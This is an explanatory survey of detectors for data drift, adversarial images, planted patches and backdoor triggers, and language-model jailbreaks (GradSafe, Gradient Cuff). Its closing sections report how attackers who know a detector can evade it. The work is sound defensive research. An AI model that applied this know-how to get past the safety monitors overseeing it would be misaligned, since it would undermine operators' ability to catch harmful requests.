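Suppose a camera's pictures have become brighter and now show a speck of dirt in one corner. The estimated loss is 0.1 with neither change, 0.1 with only the brightness, 0.5 with only the speck, and 0.7 with both. The brightness adds 0 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.1. The speck adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. Cleaning the lens is therefore more useful than correcting the brightness, even if the brightness changed far more pixels.

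XPE doesn't use gradients and works with any model. Decker and colleagues report that it outperformed several baselines on images, audio and tables with simulated faults. Its results depend on matching new inputs to similar originals. If the new batch contains objects absent from the original data, the nearest original may show something else, and the hybrid mixes two different scenes.

### Testing outputs and estimating accuracy

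The natural baseline for all these methods is a simple test on the model's outputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in batches, varying the size of the shift and the share of inputs affected. The best approach used a trained classifier to reduce each input to a few numbers, then tested whether those numbers had the same distribution in the old and new data. Classifiers trained to separate old inputs from new ones were more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful.

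The explanation shift detector is a classifier of this second kind, so it may not be the most sensitive way to test attributions. It also uses half the batch for training. None of these papers runs the simpler distribution tests on outputs, attributions and average gradients from the same network, a comparison that would show whether gradients detect a shift with fewer inputs.

Users usually want to know how much accuracy has dropped. Decker and colleagues point to proofs that, without labels, no method can estimate this for every possible shift. The lending example shows why, since the model produces the same outputs, attributions and label-free gradients whether or not the default rates have swapped.

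A network's accuracy on new data can be estimated under certain assumptions about the shift. If the predicted probabilities are still calibrated on the new data, the average confidence equals the accuracy. For a batch of 1,000 images with an average confidence of 0.85, the network would classify about 850 correctly. But calibration often fails under the kinds of shift that make an estimate necessary.

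The average gradient norm of a batch could also help estimate the network's accuracy on it. Someone could corrupt labelled images to different degrees, record the average norm and the accuracy at each level, and then read a new batch's estimated accuracy off the curve. With the predicted class as the target, the last-layer norm depends only on confidence and the size of the encoding, so it might do little better than confidence alone. The curve would also be wrong for any real shift that affects norms and accuracy differently from the corruptions.

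### Repeated tests and false alarms

A monitor tests repeatedly, so even rare false alarms add up. With one independent test a day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Dividing the daily level by 30 keeps the 30-day chance below 5%, but it doubles the number of inputs needed to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, from about 785 to about 1,590.

Control charts test after every input, and their false-alarm rates can be far from the target. Wu and Apley (2025), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, simulated the original score chart with 2,000 training examples and a target rate of 0.001 per input. The actual rate exceeded 0.06. The original method sets its limit on held-out data, and with only 1,000 held-out examples in this simulation, the limit depended almost entirely on the largest value. Wu and Apley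 say the method needs at least 10,000 held-out examples for a target this low. The fitted weights are also slightly wrong, so the average score on new data isn't exactly zero even when nothing has changed.

Wu and Apley correct the chart's limit with a bootstrap, which imitates new datasets by resampling the old one. They refit the model to each resampled dataset and apply the chart to the examples left out. This kept the false-alarm rate close to 0.001, and in a typical run the chart detected a small change 57 inputs after the change began. The example required 100 refits of a linear model. Wu and Apley point out that the refits can run in parallel, but for a large network even one refit may require too much computation.

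A rate per input is also a poor guide to how often someone has to respond. At 100,000 inputs a day, a rate of 0.001 means about 100 readings above the limit each day. Successive running averages are almost identical, so these readings would come in clusters and there would be fewer separate alarms. Wu and Apley don't calculate the average time between false alarms because it would take too much computation.

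Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, present a framework that covers cases where earlier tests have already found drift and the original training data may no longer be the right reference. They report better detection than earlier label-free methods when computing power is limited.

Large batches make even trivial shifts detectable. With a million inputs, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations moves the average by 10 times its standard error, so a test will almost certainly detect it even if it affects no decision. A monitor for a busy service therefore needs a minimum shift size for raising an alarm, as well as a significance level. Choosing that minimum requires some labelled data to show how large a shift has to be before accuracy suffers.

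## Do they catch inputs made to mislead the model?

The monitors in the previous section need many inputs, but a single input can do harm if someone designed it to mislead the model. The best-studied kind is the adversarial example, a slightly altered image. Ko and Lim tested their saliency autoencoders on such images, and Lee and colleagues tested their confounding label on them. While an unfamiliar input fools a network by accident, a crafted one is made by searching for an input that produces a wrong answer, often until the network is highly confident in that answer.

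Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog until the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. A detector based on confidence would now rate the picture as more ordinary than many real photographs of cats. GradNorm would probably accept it too, unless the picture's encoding is unusually small. But attackers usually choose their changes only for the effect on the output, so the changes may leave traces elsewhere, such as unusual gradients in earlier layers or an answer that depends on unexpected pixels.

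A detector that works on accidental anomalies won't necessarily catch inputs crafted to mislead the model. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that detectors built on the features of particular layers usually don't generalise well across crafted inputs, OOD inputs and random noise.

### Gradient norms after blurring

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, feed layer-wise gradient norms to a small classifier, much as Lee and AlRegib did, but they blur the image first:

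1. Run the network on the image and note the predicted class.
2. Blur the image slightly and run the network again.
3. Compute the loss on the blurred image, with the class from step 1 as the target, and its gradient with respect to all the weights.
4. Take the L1 norm for each layer, and feed the norms to a logistic regression trained on correctly classified and misclassified images.

The blur may undo the alteration. When the network labels the dog picture "cat" with confidence 0.99, the error at the "cat" logit is only 0.01. If the confidence falls to 0.30 on the blurred picture, the error becomes 0.70, and the last-layer norm is 70 times as large for an encoding of the same size. Lust and Condurache found that blurring helps but isn't essential.

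They compared GraN with LID, an older detector based on distances to neighbouring images in every layer. The table gives AUROC:

| Cause of the wrong answer | CIFAR-10, LID | CIFAR-10, GraN | SVHN, LID | SVHN, GraN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Multi-step attack (BIM-a) | 82.2% | 84.7% | 87.3% | 91.9% |
| Attack with a very small change (CW) | 99.2% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
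| Random noise | 81.7% | 89.2% | 80.8% | 87.8% |
| The network's ordinary mistakes | 87.3% | 89.3% | 83.5% | 91.9% |

LID did better than GraN in all seven tests on MNIST. GraN has only 35 parameters of its own on CIFAR-10 and takes 0.5% of LID's running time, although storing LID's activations in advance would narrow the gap in time.

Both detectors were trained on examples of the same attack they were tested on. This matters because attacks don't all change the gradient in the same way. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) found larger gradient norms for crafted images than for the originals with every attack except BIM-b, which produced smaller ones. BIM-b keeps altering the image after the network has changed its answer, so the network becomes very confident in the wrong answer, which shrinks the gradient when the target is the predicted class. A rule that flags large gradients would miss these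 images. A classifier that used the gradients' directions instead of their norms had a nearly perfect AUROC on a mixture of attacks.

GraN's gradient may also be unnecessary. A simpler detector could compare the predictions before and after blurring, which takes two forward passes. Lust and Condurache describe one but didn't include it in their tests.

### The spread of attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, look at how much the attributions vary within one image. They set each pixel to zero in turn and record how far the probability p of the predicted class falls:

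φᵢ = p(x) − p(x with pixel i set to zero)

The score is the interquartile range of the attributions, the width of the interval that contains their middle half. If that interval runs from 0.00 to 0.01 for an ordinary image and from −0.05 to 0.10 for a crafted one, the scores are 0.01 and 0.15. Yang and colleagues found wider spreads for crafted images and suspect that attacks push images into a region where the output is unstable. The full detector also measures the spread for neurons in inner layers and uses logistic regression to combine the results.

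This method uses no gradients. Yang and colleagues also tried a gradient-based attribution method, but masking pixels worked better. Masking is slow, however, because even a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels to mask.

With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ML-LOO's AUROC was at least 98% on each of six attacks when it had trained on the same attack. Yang and colleagues then varied how confident the CW attack made the network in its wrong answer:

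| Crafted images in training | Crafted images in the test | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Low confidence | 99.0% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Mixed confidence | Low confidence | 44.5% | 64.1% | 71.1% |
| Mixed confidence | Mixed confidence | 64.9% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Mixed confidence | High confidence | 81.6% | 96.6% | 98.8% |

The first two rows seem to use the same test images, since a fourth detector has identical scores in both. If so, changing only the training examples lowered ML-LOO's score by 28 points and left LID's below chance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, ML-LOO caught 42% of the mixed-confidence images. It was still the best detector in this test, but an attacker can use images with a range of confidence levels.

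### Which training images support the answer?

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, check whether the training images that support a prediction also resemble the input. They find the supporting images with an influence function, which estimates how the loss on a test image x would change if a training image z counted slightly more in training:

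I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss and H is its Hessian. Training images with a negative influence are helpful, because giving them more weight would lower the loss on the test image. Suppose H is the identity matrix and the test image's gradient is (2, 1). A training image with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of −3 and is helpful, while one with gradient (−1, 0) has an influence of 2 and is harmful.

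The most helpful training images for an ordinary cat picture tend to be among its nearest neighbours in the encoding, while those for a dog picture altered to pass as a cat tend to lie further away. The detector feeds the distances and neighbour ranks of the most helpful and most harmful training images to a logistic regression.

On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was at least 95% for each of six attacks. Results on CIFAR-100 varied more. The detector reached 96.6% on a multi-step attack, compared with 78.5% for the next best method. A version that used only the encoding and was trained only on the one-step attack scored 81.9% on the multi-step attack. On an attack called DeepFool, the full detector reached only 77.2%, compared with 76.7% for a plain neighbour-based method.

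The gradients may matter less than the distances. On CIFAR-10 images altered with DeepFool, the distance to the helpful images alone scored 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all the measurements together. Influence functions, which are computed from gradients, only choose which images to measure the distance to. Measuring the distance to the nearest images of the predicted class instead would show whether influence functions are needed.

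The detector needs a lot of computation because it has to compare each new input with every training image. Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images in their tests, and they say that deployment would need a much faster method.

### Finding a planted patch

Some attacks use a visible object, such as a printed sticker, that changes the network's answer in almost any picture. In others, the attacker has tampered with the network so that it responds to a particular trigger. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use saliency to locate the object, then test what it does:

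1. Compute the GradCAM map for the predicted class and cut out the region that matters most. Make further cut-outs by removing the parts that also matter for other likely classes.
2. Paste each cut-out onto 100 ordinary images and count how many now get the suspect class.
3. Fill the same area with noise and record the network's average confidence. This shows whether the cut-out changes answers merely by covering things up.
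4. Flag the input if the two results together are unusual compared with those for ordinary images.

A cut-out of a dog's head should change few of the network's answers, but a patch designed to be classified as a toaster should change most of them.

| Planted object | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a face-recognition network | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
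| Digital patch on ImageNet photographs | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch filmed next to a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The detection rates cover only images in which the object fooled the network. Chou and colleagues think detection was weaker on stop signs because the network used for them produces coarser saliency maps. In the video, a majority vote over successive frames removed all the errors.

Unlike the three previous detectors, SentiNet needs no examples of attacks. But it is designed for attacks that occupy a small region of the image, not for faint changes spread over the whole image. It also adds an estimated 2.5 seconds per image on the hardware of the time.

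### GradSafe: gradients of a compliant reply

With language models, the crafted input is often a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model's safety training should make it refuse. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, look at how the weights would have to change for the model to comply:

1. Pair a prompt with the reply "Sure", and compute the gradient of the model's loss on that reply with respect to the weights.
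2. Do this for two unsafe and two safe prompts. Cut the gradients into the rows and columns of each weight matrix, about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2 7B. In each slice, average the two unsafe gradients to get a reference.
3. Keep the slices in which the unsafe prompts' average cosine similarity to the reference exceeds the safe prompts' by more than 1. This leaves about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns.
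4. For a new prompt, compute the gradient for "Sure" in the same slices and average its cosine similarities to the reference. Flag the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), so a gap of more than 1 means that the safe prompts' gradients point, on average, away from the reference.

Xie and colleagues compared GradSafe with the moderation model Llama Guard on two datasets, ToxicChat and XSTest. Both detectors use Llama-2 7B, but Llama Guard was fine-tuned on about 10,000 labelled prompts and responses. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, and XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that test for excessive caution. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags.

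| | ToxicChat: AUPR | Precision | Recall | XSTest: AUPR | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 74% | 40% | 0.889 | 81% | 83% |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 75% | 67% | 0.936 | 86% | 95% |

GradSafe did better on both without training a detector. On XSTest, however, its precision and recall imply about 32 false alarms, or 13% of the safe prompts.

The method seems to depend on the model's own safety training. With a version of Llama-2 that lacked this training, the AUPR on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from random scores. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" gave 0.914, but the neutral "I" gave only 0.687. These results fit the idea that the useful weights are the ones that help determine whether the model refuses.

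A simpler score, the probability the model gives to "Sure", might use the same information. This probability is low when the model is about to refuse, and computing it takes only a forward pass. Xie and colleagues don't report how well this score would work.

They also use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, although many unsafe prompts aren't disguised. Good results on plainly harmful requests don't guarantee good results on disguised ones. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely tested content filters against jailbreaks.

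### Gradient Cuff: how easily does the model start refusing?

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the observation that a model may refuse a jailbreak on one attempt and answer it on the next. They sample N replies and compute the refusal loss, which is the share that aren't refusals:

f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

Hu and colleagues' detector samples several replies to a prompt and computes f, the fraction that aren't refusals. It flags the prompt immediately if f is below 0.5, for example if 7 of 10 replies are refusals. Otherwise, the prompt goes to a second check, which adds a small random vector to the embeddings (the numbers that represent the words), samples new replies and measures how much f changes. Repeating this with several random vectors gives an estimate of the gradient of f, and the detector flags the prompt if the gradient's norm is large. Hu and colleagues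 found that f changes more steeply around harmful prompts. They used harmless prompts to set the threshold for the norm so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, such as 5%.

On Vicuna-7B, the method cut the average success rate of six types of jailbreak from 76.7% to 25.7%. It needs up to N(P + 1) replies per prompt, or 110 if N and P are both 10, although generating them in parallel reduces the delay.

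The estimated norm also contains sampling noise. If the model never refuses a harmless prompt, f is 1 every time and the estimate is zero. If it refuses a fifth of the time, f varies between samples by chance, so the estimate is above zero even if the true gradient is zero. The second check may therefore partly measure how mixed the replies are, which the first sample already shows. Flagging every prompt with more than a few refusals would be a useful comparison.

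### Newer tests on harmless prompts and conversations

In the tests in *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, Gradient Cuff wrongly flagged an average of 11.1% of harmless prompts on Vicuna-13B, the highest rate in the paper's comparison for that model. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, it flagged 13.9%. Vicuna-13B dates from 2023, so the rates may differ on current models.

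*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) applied GradSafe to conversations with several turns. The detector did well when the harmless conversations were synthetic but much worse when they were real ones from WildChat, and thresholds set on the synthetic data didn't transfer to the real data. Using only the last few turns worked better than using the full history, but successful Crescendo attacks, which escalate gradually, were still hard to tell from harmless conversations.

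### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors that did well on a fixed set of attacks have often done much worse against an attacker who knew how they worked. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) tested a rule based on the size of the input gradient. The rule caught 96% to 100% of images from three standard attacks but only 22% of images made to evade it, though the evasive images needed larger alterations. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that an attack aimed at the GradSafe detector made it ineffective.

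Some detectors were more robust in their developers' own tests. The accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' detector fell only from 92% to 91%, and Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet resisted seven attacks on its components. But a stronger attack might still succeed, and people who built a defence have less reason to look for one. A fair evaluation should therefore let an independent group design attacks with full knowledge of the detector.

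A test of these detectors should also include several models, as well as types of attack and levels of confidence that the detector didn't train on. The harmless inputs should come from real use, and the threshold should be fixed before the test. Cohen and colleagues discarded ordinary images that the network had misclassified. This makes the task easier, because GraN's results show that ordinary mistakes can also trigger a gradient detector.

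Detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rate and the delay the detector adds. *SoK* (2025) compared language-model guardrails on all three and found that several of the strongest defences also blocked more harmless prompts.

Finally, an attacker can try more than once. If a detector has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 64%. Those 20 attempts would also raise about 19 alarms, so an operator who can link the alarms to one account has a good chance of stopping the attacker early.
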